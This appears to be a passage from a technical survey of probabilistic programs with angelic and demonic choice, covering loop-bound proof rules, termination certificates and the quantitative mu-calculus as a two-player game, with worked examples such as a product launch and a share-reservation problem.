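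Moving the choice earlier works for Monty Hall because the contestant learns nothing useful before deciding. If Max does learn something useful, Max can instead pick a complete plan at the start, with one action for each possible observation. The number of plans grows quickly, and two actions and ten observations already make 1,024. Choosing the plan first also reveals it to Min if Min moves later. In the guessing program, Max can secure ½ by guessing at random if neither player can see the other's move. The two possible orders of moves give 1 and 0 instead, so simultaneous moves need a richer model.

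### Running sets of distributions in sequence

The rules in the table avoid a long-standing problem in this field. When Min makes all the choices, mapping each state to the set of distributions that Min can bring about seems more direct, but it makes running two programs in sequence hard to define. After the first program has run, the state is random, and each possible state leads to its own set of distributions for the second program. Composing the programs requires turning a distribution over these sets into a single set of distributions. A distributive law, similar to a(b + c) = ab + ac in arithmetic, would make this possible, but Zilberstein and colleagues credit Varacca and Winskel with showing in 2006 that no suitable way of composing arbitrary sets of distributions exists.

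The *convex powerset of distributions monad*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, includes a short calculation in which an irrelevant coin toss changes the meaning of a program. Let Min choose between outcomes x and y, which gives the set {x, y}. If the program first tosses a fair coin and ignores the result, its meaning should stay the same. But Min can now pick x on heads and y on tails, which adds a third member to the set, the even mixture of x and y.

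The usual fix is *convex closure*, which makes the set convex from the start. Both versions of the program then mean the set of all mixtures of x and y. As with the nearly fair coin, the added mixtures never change a minimum. In *An Adequacy Theorem Between Mixed Powerdomains and Probabilistic Concurrency*, Neves proves that models built from convex sets agree with the step-by-step execution of concurrent programs, in which a scheduler decides which process runs next. If a program ends with probability above ½ under every scheduler, a search procedure can therefore confirm it, even though there are uncountably many schedulers.

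Convex closure does not make chance and choice interchangeable. Morgan, McIver and Sanders (1999), in *Probably Hoare?*, compare two programs with outcomes A, B and C:

- *fair*: Min picks either A or a fair coin toss between B and C;
- *unfair*: a fair coin lands first, and Min then picks A or B on heads, and A or C on tails.

The two programs guarantee the same probability for every event. For example, both guarantee a ½ probability of avoiding B, and neither guarantees any chance of reaching it. But if the reward is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, *fair* guarantees an expected reward of 1 and *unfair* only ½, because Min can pick A on heads and C on tails.

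The difference appears when another program follows. Suppose the next step succeeds with probability ½ from A, always from B and never from C. Success then has a guaranteed probability of ½ after *fair* and ¼ after *unfair*. These values cannot be calculated from a table of event probabilities for the first program, so the rules must use real-valued payoffs even if the analyst only cares about one event at the end. The law that would move chance to the start is unacceptable because it would make the two programs equal.

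All of this concerns a single chooser. When Max also makes choices, we are at the top level of McIver and Morgan's hierarchy of transformers, where function composition still works but convex sets no longer suffice.

### An angel that makes copies

In *Probability and Angelic Nondeterminism with Multiset Semantics*, Ong, Ma and Kozen (2024) avoid the problem for angelic choice by replacing sets with *multisets*, which record how many times each element occurs. A run begins with one agent. At each choice, an agent splits into one copy per branch, and the copies then act independently and toss their own coins. A program's meaning is a probability distribution over multisets of results.

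Unlike sets, multisets do have a distributive law with chance, which Dash and Staton and, independently, Jacobs had recently discovered. Ong and Kozen (2026), in *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism*, show that it is ordinary multiplication over addition. Write each result as a variable, chance as a weighted sum and choice as a product. Two copies that each toss a fair coin, with faces h and t, give

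(½h + ½t)(½h + ½t) = ¼h² + ½ht + ¼t².

Both copies get heads with probability ¼, they differ with probability ½, and both get tails with probability ¼. A set would lose this information, because {h, h} is the same set as {h}. Ong and Kozen use the polynomials to build an algorithm that always determines whether two programs in their language have the same meaning.

This angel runs a copy of the program for each choice instead of maximizing anything. When the guessing program guesses before the coin toss, each of the two copies makes a different guess and tosses its own coin, so at least one is right with probability 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾. A maximizing player is right with probability only ½. When the coin toss comes first, both copies face the same bit and exactly one guesses it correctly, so at least one succeeds with probability 1, as in the game.

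A maximizing player who chooses between options that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 succeeds with probability 0.9. If two copies of the program try one option each, independently, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. The higher figure applies to a search that can try both options and needs only one success, not to a player who must choose once. Both models are "angelic" in the sense that the programmer, not an adversary, controls the choice.

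Ong and colleagues call it a "common but erroneous view" that a single agent makes the choices and draws on a stock of random bits. They object that different branches might use the same bit and so would not be independent. This matters for their algebra, which keeps all branches, but it does not affect the value of a game. Only one branch of a game is played, so the expected payoff does not depend on coin flips in the others.

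### Bounds on loops

For a loop "while b do C", let Φ(X) be the function that equals wp(C, X) where b holds and f elsewhere. The value of the loop is the smallest solution of X = Φ(X). We can approach it from below by starting with X = 0 and applying Φ repeatedly. Each application includes longer runs, and unfinished runs get a payoff of 0.

To prove an upper bound, it is enough to guess a nonnegative expectation I and check that Φ(I) ≤ I in every state. Since 0 ≤ I and Φ is monotone, Φ(0) ≤ Φ(I) ≤ I. Repeating this step shows that Φ(Φ(0)) and all later iterates are at most I, and so is their limit. This rule, called Park induction, relies only on monotonicity. Minimum, maximum and weighted average are all monotone, so the rule works with both players present.

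For example, suppose a fair coin ends a loop on heads. On tails, a second fair coin selects Max or Min, who adds 1 or 2 to x, and the loop repeats. The payoff is the final x. Let I be x + 1.5 while the loop is running and x once it has stopped. For a running loop,

Φ(I) = ½x + ½ × ( ½(x + 2 + 1.5) + ½(x + 1 + 1.5) ) = x + 1.5,

so the value is at most x + 1.5. If Max made every choice, as in a similar loop that Batz and colleagues analyse, it would be x + 2.

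*Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for HeyVL programs that checks such inequalities automatically once the user has supplied I. One example is a protocol that sends packets over an unreliable channel and gives up on a packet after m failed attempts. If each attempt fails with probability 0.01, the paper bounds the probability of giving up on at least one of k packets by 1 − (1 − 0.01^m)^k, which is about 1% for 100 packets with two attempts each. The formula covers every k and m.

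Lower bounds are harder, because reversing the inequality does not give a valid rule. Suppose that in each round Max can stop and win with probability ½, or wait. While the loop is running, Φ(I) = max(½, I). The constant I = 1 satisfies I ≤ Φ(I), but the game's value is only ½. The inequality holds because waiting leaves I unchanged, and it does not require Max ever to stop.

One sufficient condition has three parts. I must be bounded and satisfy I ≤ Φ(I), and the loop must end with probability 1, whatever Min does, when Max always takes a branch that attains the maximum in Φ(I). The expected value of I then never falls from one round to the next, and runs still unfinished after many rounds contribute almost nothing to it. The waiting game fails the third part. Morgan's rule for programs with only demonic choice already handled termination separately and kept expectations between 0 and 1.

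Boundedness is necessary too. Suppose a loop stops with probability ½ in each round and otherwise adds 1 to x. It ends with probability 1, after two rounds on average, and its value is x + 1. But I = x + 1 + 2^x also satisfies I = Φ(I), since ½x + ½(x + 2 + 2^(x+1)) = x + 1 + 2^x. This I is not a lower bound on the loop's value, because at x = 0 it equals 2 and the true value is 1.

A safe alternative is to count only the runs that finish within a fixed number of rounds. In the loop with both players, ten rounds from x = 0 give 1.48, close to the upper bound of 1.5. Caesar supports this method, along with several rules that have termination conditions, and warns users when they combine a rule with the wrong kind of bound. The right kind of bound for each rule depends on which fixed point defines the loop. For a greatest fixed point, which assigns value to runs that never end, Park induction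 proves lower bounds and finite unrolling proves upper bounds.

### From a proof to a strategy

A proof that Max can achieve some value also contains information about how to achieve it. Batz and colleagues use this information to construct a new program. At each choice, they compute the value of each branch and tighten the conditions so that a branch may run only where it is optimal. Suppose a player can set x to y or to z, a fair coin then either doubles x or sets it to 0, and the player wants the final x to be small. The coin flip doesn't change the expected value of x, so the branches have expected values y and z. The new program allows the first branch where y ≤ z and the second where z ≤ y. If y = z, both remain available, because the method removes only suboptimal choices.

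The procedure is mechanical for programs without loops, but the user has to supply an I for each loop, and the method does not find or check it. Batz and colleagues apply the method to a version of Nim in which players take turns removing one, two or three tokens and whoever takes the last one loses. The opponent moves first and plays at random. Given a suitable I, the method produces a program that wins with probability at least 2/3 for any initial number of tokens. The program leaves the opponent with one more than a multiple of 4 tokens whenever it can. When the program itself faces such a number, it may make any legal move, because none is better than another.

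In a model with infinitely many states, there may be no best strategy for maximizing, a problem that does not arise when minimizing. Suppose Max can stop in any round n and collect n/(n + 1). The value is 1, because Max can get as close to 1 as desired by waiting, but no strategy earns 1. In every round, waiting is worth 1 and stopping is worth less, so if Max always takes the more valuable branch, Max never stops and collects nothing. Finite models with one player always have an optimal memoryless strategy. For programs in general, *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* proves that strategies that fix one choice for each state can get arbitrarily close to the maximum.

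Batz and colleagues treat programs with one kind of choice at a time, and so do several newer logics. Zilberstein and colleagues' logic allows only demonic choice. It describes whole distributions of outcomes instead of one expected value, so they can prove, for instance, that a program produces a perfectly fair coin from one whose bias an adversary keeps changing. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* gives an algorithm that computes explicit formulas for loop-free programs in which a player may pick any number, again with separate calculations for the minimum and the maximum. Caesar, by contrast, lets users mix both kinds of choice in one program and so encode two-player stochastic games, according to Schröer and colleagues. Caesar can also pass programs to a model checker, which needs no loop invariant, but this produces Markov decision processes, which have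 only one player.

*Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism* (Mamouras, 2016) gives proof rules for programs with both players but no chance. The rules derive every valid claim of the form "Max can ensure this condition at the end", and each proof yields a strategy for Max. Runs that never end count as wins for Max. Mamouras also shows that deciding whether such a claim is valid takes exponential time in the worst case, whatever algorithm is used.

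### Will the program end?

Since so many lower bounds depend on termination, it needs a proof method of its own. Here Max tries to end the program and Min tries to keep it running. A *ranking supermartingale* is a function η that gives each state a nonnegative number and, for some fixed ε > 0, falls by at least ε on average at every step until the program ends:

- where Max chooses, η is at most η(s) − ε in at least one of the states that can follow s;
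- where Min chooses, η is at most η(s) − ε in all of them;
- where chance decides, the weighted average of η over the next states is at most η(s) − ε.

If Max keeps taking branches that lower η, the program ends with probability 1 whatever Min does. The expected number of steps from s is at most η(s)/ε, because a quantity that starts at η(s) and loses ε per step on average would otherwise become negative.

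*Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that combines coin flips with helpful and hostile choices. The program starts with x = 0 and runs while x ≥ 0. In each round, Max is chosen with probability 0.6 and Min with probability 0.4, and the chosen player moves x up or down by 1. Let η = x + 1. If Max always moves down and Min always moves up, the expected value of η after a round is 0.6x + 0.4(x + 2) = (x + 1) − 0.2. Since η starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 per round on average, the expected number of rounds is at most 1/0.2 = 5.

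Chatterjee and colleagues also use standard inequalities for sums of random steps to bound the probability of unusually long runs. In this example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the program is still running after n rounds with probability at most e^(−0.02n), which is below 1 in 20,000 for n = 500. If Max and Min each moved with probability ½, there would be no downward drift. The program would still end with probability 1, but its expected running time would be infinite, and no ranking supermartingale would exist.

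Their main complexity result concerns finding a linear η automatically for programs whose arithmetic is all linear. If the program has no angelic choices, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether such an η exists. With angelic choices the problem is NP-hard, even if the program has no chance or demonic choice. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give one for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The best upper bound they give is PSPACE, meaning that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve the problem.

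The reason lies in the words "all" and "at least one" in the definition. The unknowns are the coefficients of η. At Min's choices, η must fall on every branch, so each branch requires one linear inequality to hold throughout a region described by the program's conditions. By Farkas' lemma, the inequality holds there exactly when it follows from a weighted sum of those conditions. The numbers in the conditions are known and only the weights are new unknowns, so the requirement stays linear, and linear programming can solve it.

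At Max's choices, η has to fall on only one branch, which can differ between parts of the region. The constraints must therefore rule out any point where η falls on none of the branches. To do this, they multiply unknown weights by the conditions under which each branch fails, and those conditions contain the unknown coefficients of η. The constraints are therefore quadratic, and solving quadratic constraints is NP-hard in general.

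The gap applies to the search for linear certificates, and a program without one may still terminate. The gap disappears if someone supplies Max's strategy as linear conditions on the variables, because only chance and Min's choices then remain and the polynomial-time algorithm applies.

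## An investor against a market: the quantitative mu-calculus as a game

In the previous section, a while loop that never ends yields 0. That suits a program that is supposed to finish, but a controller or a network protocol is supposed to keep running, so an endless run can be a success. The *mu-calculus* is a logic for such systems. In Kozen's 1983 version, each formula is true or false in each state, and formulas can contain least and greatest fixed points, written μ and ν. Two 1997 papers, one by Morgan and McIver and one by Michael Huth and Marta Kwiatkowska, introduced a quantitative version, in which each formula has a value between 0 and 1 in each state.

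Formulas with several fixed points are hard to understand from their equations alone, so Colin Stirling explained Kozen's logic as a game between two players. McIver and Morgan's *Games, probability and the quantitative µ-calculus qMµ* explains the quantitative version as a gambling game between two players.

### Formulas and moves

A position in the game consists of the current state and the part of the formula still to be played. The table gives the value of each kind of formula in a state s, and the move that follows when play reaches that formula in s.

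| Formula | Value in state s | Move in the game |
|---|---|---|
| A (a fixed expectation) | A(s) | the game ends and pays A(s) |
| {k}φ | the expected value of φ after the random transition k from s | chance picks the next state, and play continues with φ |
| min(φ, ψ) | the smaller of the two values | Min picks φ or ψ |
| max(φ, ψ) | the larger of the two values | Max picks φ or ψ |
| if G then φ else ψ | the value of φ if s satisfies G, otherwise the value of ψ | play continues with φ or ψ accordingly |
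| μX.φ | the least solution of X = φ | play continues with φ, and comes back to φ whenever it reaches X |
| νX.φ | the greatest solution of X = φ | the same as for μ |

The middle column defines the logic qMμ without mentioning players. The papers write ⊓ and ⊔ for min and max. The variable X stands for a function from states to numbers between 0 and 1. The language has no negation, so every formula is monotone in X, which guarantees that the least and greatest solutions exist.

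A play that ends pays the A(s) it ends on. An endless play pays 0 if the fixed point that keeps recurring is a μ and 1 if it is a ν. To identify that fixed point when loops are nested, McIver and Morgan, in *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, use a device of Stirling's. Each time play enters a loop from outside, the loop gets a fresh colour, which it keeps for as long as play returns to it through X. If play enters an inner loop anew on every round of an outer loop, the inner loop gets a new colour each time, so only the outer loop's colour recurs forever. In every endless play exactly one colour occurs infinitely often, and the fixed point that produced it determines the payoff.

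The formulas μX.X and νX.X loop forever, and their values are 0 and 1 respectively. *A Novel Stochastic Game Via the Quantitative μ-calculus* (McIver and Morgan, 2006) uses μX.X in a small game. A fair coin selects one of two states, and Min then either ends the game with a payoff of 1 or enters μX.X. If Min ends the game in one state and loops in the other, the expected payoff is ½. Min can do better by looping in both states, so the value of the game is 0.

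A transition can also stop the game. The probabilities of the next states then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of an immediate payment. In one of McIver and Morgan's examples, a transition leads to each of two states with probability ¼ and otherwise stops the game and pays 0.80, so the immediate payment contributes ½ × 0.80 = 0.40 to the expected payoff. Hugh Everett allowed such payments in his "recursive games" of 1957. Discounting is a special case. If every transition stops the game with probability 0.01 and pays nothing, each further step reduces the value of a later payoff by 1%.

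### When to launch a product

The 2002 paper illustrates the game with a problem small enough to solve by hand. A large company can launch a new program now, at low quality, or go on developing it while a smaller rival works on a competing product. Each step of development raises the quality q by Δq and the cost c by Δc, up to fixed limits. A launch pays q − c if the rival has not published yet and nothing if it has. The company estimates that the rival will publish with a probability of *at most* 1/3 per step. McIver and Morgan express "at most" by letting Min decide at every step whether the rival considers publishing. If it does, it publishes with probability 1/3. The formula is

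μX. max( profit, min({k₀}X, {k₁}X) ),

where k₀ is a step of development during which the rival does nothing, and k₁ is a step during which it may publish. The fixed point is a least one because a company that never launches earns nothing. (Strictly, the profit has to be scaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

Write d for the net gain per step, Δq − Δc, and suppose that it is positive and that the limits are far away. Min always does best by letting the rival consider publishing. A company that plans to launch after n steps therefore finds the market still open with probability (2/3)ⁿ and expects to earn n(2/3)ⁿd:

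| Steps of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit, in units of d | 0 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 64/81 |

The value of the game is 8d/9, where d is the net gain per step, and the company can get it by waiting either two steps or three. We find the same tie by working forwards. If the market is open after n steps, launching is worth nd, and waiting one more step before launching is worth (2/3)(n + 1)d. Waiting is better at n = 1, the two are equal at n = 2, and launching is better from n = 3 on.

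The calculation above follows the paper's diagram, in which a rival that has published stays published. The printed definition of k₁, however, can set the record back to "not published". This slip does not affect the value, because once the rival has published, Min can choose k₀ at every step, and k₀ leaves the record unchanged.

McIver and Morgan chose this example because its answer is an average profit, which cannot be expressed in a logic that can only compare the probability of an event with a threshold.

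### When to reserve the shares

The longer version of the paper replaces the launch with a more complicated market. An investor may reserve a fixed batch of shares in one company on the first day of any month, and must decide when to do so. The shares arrive one month later, and the investor can sell them at that day's price.

The state has three components:

- v, the market value of the batch, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10;
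- p, the probability that v will rise in the coming month, a multiple of 0.1;
- c, a cap on v, initially $10.

The transition "month" combines three steps, all decided by chance. First, v rises by $1 with probability p and otherwise falls by $1, but it never drops below 0 or rises above the cap. Then p changes by 0.1. If v is below $5, p rises with probability 2/3, and if v is above $5, p falls with probability 2/3. At $5, p is equally likely to rise or fall. Finally, the cap drops by $1 with probability ½, because the company is in slow decline.

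Max plays the investor and Min plays the market. Min has only one kind of move. If the investor lets a month go by without reserving, Min may bar the investor from reserving at the start of the next one, but Min can't do this two months in a row. With Sold for the function that returns v, the formula is

μX. max( {month}Sold, {month} min(X, {month}X) ).

Max picks one of the two parts of the outer maximum. In the first, Max reserves, a month passes and the game pays v. In the second, Max waits, a month passes and Min moves. Min can either return play to X immediately or impose the bar, which delays the return by another month. Max moves at every return to X before Min can move again, so Min cannot impose the bar twice in a row. An investor who never reserves gets nothing, so the fixed point is again a least one.

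If the cap stayed at $10, the investor could wait for a month in which v is at least $9 and p is 1. Such a month is certain to come eventually, and a reservation made then would be sure to pay $10. But the cap falls, so waiting can cost the investor money. One natural rule of thumb is to reserve when the rising value meets the falling cap, since there is nothing to gain by waiting longer.

McIver and Morgan computed the value of the game by iterating from 0, as for a while loop. The table gives their results for p = 0.5 and a cap of $10. The last column assumes that the investor follows the rule of thumb and Min makes the moves that are worst for the investor.

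| Share value now ($) | Expected value if the investor reserves now | Value of the game | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.16 | 3.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.30 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.55 | 3.97 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 4.88 | 4.17 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.24 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 4.65 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.61 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.78 |
| 10 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

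The rule of thumb is poor advice at almost every starting share value. It costs the investor about 50 cents from $0, $1.35 from $5, and more than $2 from $9, where the investor waits for the share to rise by one more dollar. It gives the best result only from $10, where the share value has already reached the cap.

A theorem of McIver and Morgan gives a better rule, which is to reserve exactly when the expected share value in one month is at least the value of the whole game. For p = 0.5 and a cap of $10, the two columns agree from $6 upward, so the investor should reserve at $6 or more and wait below that. The investor has to repeat the comparison every month with the new p and c. If reserving and waiting are worth the same, the investor should reserve, because an investor who waited at every tie might never reserve, like the player in the previous section who could always stop later.

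The right move depends on the payoff as well as on the market. Suppose a client wants shares worth at least $6 on delivery, and the investor wants the best chance of providing them. In the formula, a function that is 1 where v ≥ 6 and 0 elsewhere replaces Sold. Reserving at $6 now succeeds with probability 0.50, because the share value is equally likely to go to $7 or $5. The value of the new game at $6 is 0.56, so the investor should wait, whereas an investor seeking a high expected price in the same market should reserve. Waiting helps because the share value may reach $7, and a reservation at $7 cannot fail, since the share value drops by at most $1 in a month.

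Gethin Norman checked the market calculation with the model checker PRISM and the mathematics package MatLab. At the time, PRISM could only treat the choices in a model as all minimizing or all maximizing, so he used MatLab for the part that mixed the two.

### Why the logic and the game agree

The investor's table comes from the middle column of the first table, which is plain arithmetic on functions. Its numbers can serve as investment advice only if the players can achieve them. The *maximin* is what Max can secure by committing first, and the *minimax* is what Max can get when Min commits first. McIver and Morgan prove that on a finite state space, for every qMμ formula, the maximin, the minimax and the value defined by the logic are equal. Both players also have optimal memoryless strategies, provided the state includes the current place in the formula. Everett's results covered a single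 least fixed point. The new theorem allows any nesting of least and greatest fixed points, but requires the players to take turns.

The proof starts by fixing both strategies, which leaves only random moves. These form a tree of possible plays. The expected payoff over this tree equals the value the logic gives when the strategies decide every maximum and minimum. This equality can be checked for one kind of formula at a time, and only the fixed points are difficult. For those, the proof cuts off every play that has returned to the loop n times and assigns it a payoff of 0 for μ or 1 for ν. The expected payoff of the shortened game is the nth approximation to the fixed point, and the equality still holds in the limit.

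Next comes a lemma that removes choices from a formula. For every formula φ there are fixed tests on the state, such as "take the left branch if v is at least 6", that can replace all of Min's choices without changing the value. Other tests can replace all of Max's choices. Call the resulting formulas φ(Min fixed) and φ(Max fixed). Then

minimax ≤ value of φ(Min fixed) = value of φ = value of φ(Max fixed) ≤ maximin.

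The first inequality holds because Min can commit to the tests, and Max then gets no more than the value obtained by taking the maximum at each of Max's choices. The last inequality holds by the same argument with the roles exchanged. Since the maximin never exceeds the minimax, all five quantities are equal, and the tests are the optimal memoryless strategies.

Tests for Min's choices inside a least fixed point are easy to find. In each state, the test selects the branch that is smaller when X equals the value of the loop. That value still solves the equation, so the new least solution is no higher than the old one. It is also no lower, because neither branch is ever below the minimum of both.

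This recipe fails for Max's choices. In the waiting game from the previous section, μX.max(½, X), stopping and waiting are equally good at X = ½, so the test might make Max wait forever. Everett instead compared the branches at numbers slightly below the value. At X = 0.49, stopping is worth 0.50 and waiting is worth 0.49, so the test makes Max stop. In general, for any ε > 0 there is an approximation within ε of the value such that applying the formula strictly increases the approximation wherever it is positive. The branches that produce this increase guarantee Max the value to within ε. The last step needs the state space to be finite, so that there are only finitely many possible tests. One set of tests must then work for arbitrarily small ε, and that set achieves the value exactly.

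The proof for greatest fixed points follows by symmetry from the one for least fixed points. Each payoff y becomes 1 − y, μ is swapped with ν, and maximum is swapped with minimum. This turns a transition that stops and pays 0 into one that stops and pays 1, so the proof works only if the language allows transitions with payments.

### What nested fixed points express

A fixed point on its own can describe something that should always hold or something that should happen eventually. Write ○φ for the value of φ after one full round of the game, including the players' choices and the random moves. Let "safe" be the function that is 1 in safe states and 0 in unsafe ones. The safety formula

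νX. min(safe, ○X)

gives the greatest probability with which Max can keep the system in safe states forever. Its nth approximation, starting from 1 everywhere, is the greatest probability of staying safe for n steps. In the game, Min can end the play with a payoff of 0 as soon as the state is unsafe. If that never happens, play goes round the ν loop forever and pays 1.

The formula μX.max(goal, ○X) gives the greatest probability of reaching a goal. McIver and Morgan (2002), in *Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in the quantitative temporal logic qTL*, work out this probability for a program with a counter n. In each round the program stops with probability 1/n² and otherwise adds 1 to n. If n starts at 2, the successive approximations to the probability of ever stopping are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, with limit 1/2. For a general starting value n, the probability is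 1/n. If the program stopped with the same positive probability in every round, however small, it would eventually stop with probability 1. McIver and Morgan show that in a finite state space, whether an event is certain to happen eventually depends only on which transitions have positive probability, not on the exact probabilities. This result does not apply to the counter program because it has infinitely many states.

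When the goal is more general than an event, the same formula describes a stopping problem. In each state, Max decides whether to stop and collect the state's worth or to continue, and receives 0 if it never stops. The investor's formula has this form but also includes Min's bar.

To express that something happens again and again takes two fixed points. The recurrence formula

νY. μX. (if B then ○Y else ○X)

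gives the greatest probability with which Max can make the system visit B infinitely often. Outside B, play circles in the inner loop. Each visit to B sends it back to the outer loop. A play that visits B infinitely often therefore repeats the outer ν loop forever and pays 1, whereas a play that stops visiting B is stuck in the inner μ loop and pays 0. Exchanging the two binders, to μY.νX, gives the opposite property, that B occurs only finitely often.

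Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 on each working day and, once broken, is repaired with probability ½ on each following day. The probability that it works every day is the limit of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0, but the probability that it works on infinitely many days is 1. If one breakdown in a hundred is beyond repair, the probability that a working day is followed by another, immediately or after a repair, is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. The inner fixed point gives the probability of reaching another working day, and the outer one iterates this calculation, so its approximations are the powers of 0.999. The probability of at least a thousand further working days is still about 0.37, but the powers tend to 0, so the machine now works on infinitely many days with probability 0.

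Two formulas that sound alike in English can have different values. McIver and Morgan give an example with two states, A and B. From A, a step leads to A or B with probability ½ each, and from B it always leads to A. Starting from A, the system eventually reaches B with probability 1. But the formula μX.max({k}atB, {k}X), where atB is 1 in B and 0 in A, has value ½, because Max must decide before a step whether its result will count. In the formula μX.{k}max(atB, X), Max decides after the step, and the value is 1. The values differ for the same reason as in the guessing program, where the order of the guess and the coin flip mattered.

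Chance isn't needed for such a mismatch. In de Alfaro, in *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, an example has three states, and only Min has a choice. In state s, Min can stay or move on to t. From t play goes to u, where it remains. Let B hold in s and u but not in t. Every play ends up in B for good, either in s or in u. A natural formula for "eventually always B" is

μX. max( ○X, νY. min(B, ○Y) ),

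and yet its value in s is 0. In this game Max has to declare the moment from which B will hold forever. If Max makes the declaration in s, Min moves to t. If Max never makes it, Min stays in s and the μ loop pays 0. The formula μY.νX.(if B then ○X else ○Y) asks for no declaration and has value 1. De Alfaro describes a class of formulas, recognisable from their syntax, for which the value in the game always equals the best expected result that Max can guarantee when one evaluates the formula on each play separately. The safety and recurrence formulas above have this property.

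Some endless plays should pay neither 0 nor 1. In an example from McIver and Morgan's 2006 paper, two players must divide twenty $1 coins. Min offers Max some number of coins, Max accepts or refuses, and after a refusal Min makes another offer. With payoffs measured as a share of the pile, the loop's equation sets X equal to the minimum, over all possible offers, of the larger of the offer and X. Every number from 0 to 1 solves this equation, since Min can always offer nothing. The game's value therefore depends entirely on what endless haggling pays, which is 0 under a least fixed point, so that Min gets everything, and 1 under a greatest fixed point, so that Max does.

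McIver and Morgan add a fixed point under which endless play pays a chosen amount x. For the coins, x = ½ gives an even split. The new operator can be reduced to the old ones. In place of a loop body Φ(X), take

νY. μZ. Φ( max(Z, min(Y, x)) ).

At each return to the loop, Max can take Z or pass the decision to Min. If Max keeps taking Z forever, the payoff is 0. Min can end the game with a payoff of x or take Y, which gives a payoff of 1 if it recurs forever. Max can therefore guarantee a payoff of at least x for endless play, and Min can limit it to at most x. The reduction shows that the extended game has a value and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies.

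This is useful for an investor who cares about profit, meaning the change in the share value between reservation and delivery. The change can be negative, so never reserving, which gives a profit of 0, is neither the worst result nor the best. For p = 0.5 and a cap of $10, the best expected profit falls from 59 cents at a share value of $0 to 33 cents at $5 and 18 cents at $10. Reserving immediately at $10 would lose 50 cents on average, so the investor gains by waiting for better odds.

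### Infinite models and independent events

The proof of the equivalence fails on an infinite state space, because a player may have no optimal strategy, and even coming close to the value may require unlimited memory. But *On the Equivalence of Game and Denotational Semantics for the Probabilistic µ-Calculus* (Mio, 2012) proves that the equivalence still holds, since the value in the logic equals both the maximin and the minimax in every model, finite or infinite.

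For a least fixed point, the maximin and minimax both solve the loop's equation, so neither is below the least solution. Both equal it because Min can hold the payoff to within any ε of that solution. Min plays nearly optimally in the game that ends at the first return to the loop, and allows a smaller error after each return, such as ε/2, then ε/4, then ε/8, so the errors add up to at most ε. If play returns forever, the payoff is 0, so Min's bound still holds.

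qMμ cannot express the probability that two independent events both happen. If each has probability ½, both happen with probability ¼, but the formula min(φ, ψ) has value ½ because Min selects only one of the two for testing. *Probabilistic modal μ-calculus with independent product* (Mio, 2012) adds a product, φ·ψ, and its dual, the *coproduct* 1 − (1 − φ)(1 − ψ). When play reaches either of them, it splits into two games that continue independently. Max has to win both games for the product and at least one for the coproduct. With two chances of ½, the coproduct is ¾, the same as for the angel that sent out two copies of itself in the guessing program.

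Inside a fixed point, these operators can test whether a probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The formula μX.(φ coproduct X) gives Max an unlimited number of independent attempts at φ, and one success is enough. If φ has value ½, the approximations ½, ¾, 7/8, ... converge to 1. If φ has value 0, they stay at 0. The formula is therefore 1 if φ has a positive probability and 0 otherwise. Similarly, νX.(φ·X) requires infinitely many attempts to all succeed, so it is 1 only if φ has probability 1. Mio's doctoral thesis, *Game semantics for probabilistic modal μ-calculi* (2012), adds two more operators that let the logic also express conditions such as "with probability at least 0.75".

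The splitting games are much harder to analyse than the original ones. The set of plays that Max wins can be so complicated that the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether it has a well-defined probability. Mio's proof that the logic and the game agree for the product therefore assumes Martin's Axiom, an additional axiom consistent with the usual ones.

### Payoffs without an upper limit

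Memoryless strategies can also fail in a finite game without chance if payoffs have no upper limit. In *Model Checking Games for the Quantitative mu-Calculus*, Fischer, Grädel and Kaiser (2008) study a version of the logic with values from 0 to infinity, in which each move multiplies the final payoff by a factor that may be greater or less than 1. An endless play has a payoff of 0 or infinity. A formula's value still equals the value of its game if negation is defined as 1/x. Fischer and colleagues prove that no other definition preserves the usual symmetries between minimum and maximum and between μ and ν.

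However, the players may now need to count. Suppose that Min can go round a first loop any number of times, halving the payoff each time, and that Max can then go round a second loop, doubling it each time. Staying in the first loop forever gives a payoff of infinity and staying in the second forever gives 0, so both players have to leave eventually. To make up for Min's halvings, Max has to go round at least as often as Min did. A memoryless Max either leaves at once or never leaves, and so cannot guarantee a payoff above 0. No finite memory is enough either, because Min can always go round more often than Max can count. One of Fischer and colleagues' examples has this structure, and in it Max needs infinite memory even to get near the value of the game. *Model Checking the Quantitative mu-Calculus on Linear Hybrid Systems* (Fischer and Kaiser, 2012) extended the logic to systems that combine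 discrete steps with continuously changing quantities.

### Players who move at the same time

In all the games so far, the players take turns. De Alfaro, reporting joint work with Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar, lets them move simultaneously, as in Shapley's original stochastic games. A single operator, pre(X), replaces the separate moves of Max, Min and chance. Each player picks a probability distribution over their own moves, and pre(X) is the largest expected value of X in the next state that Max can guarantee. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, this value is the same whichever player picks first. The guessing program needed this richer model because the players choose the guess and the bit without seeing each other's choice.

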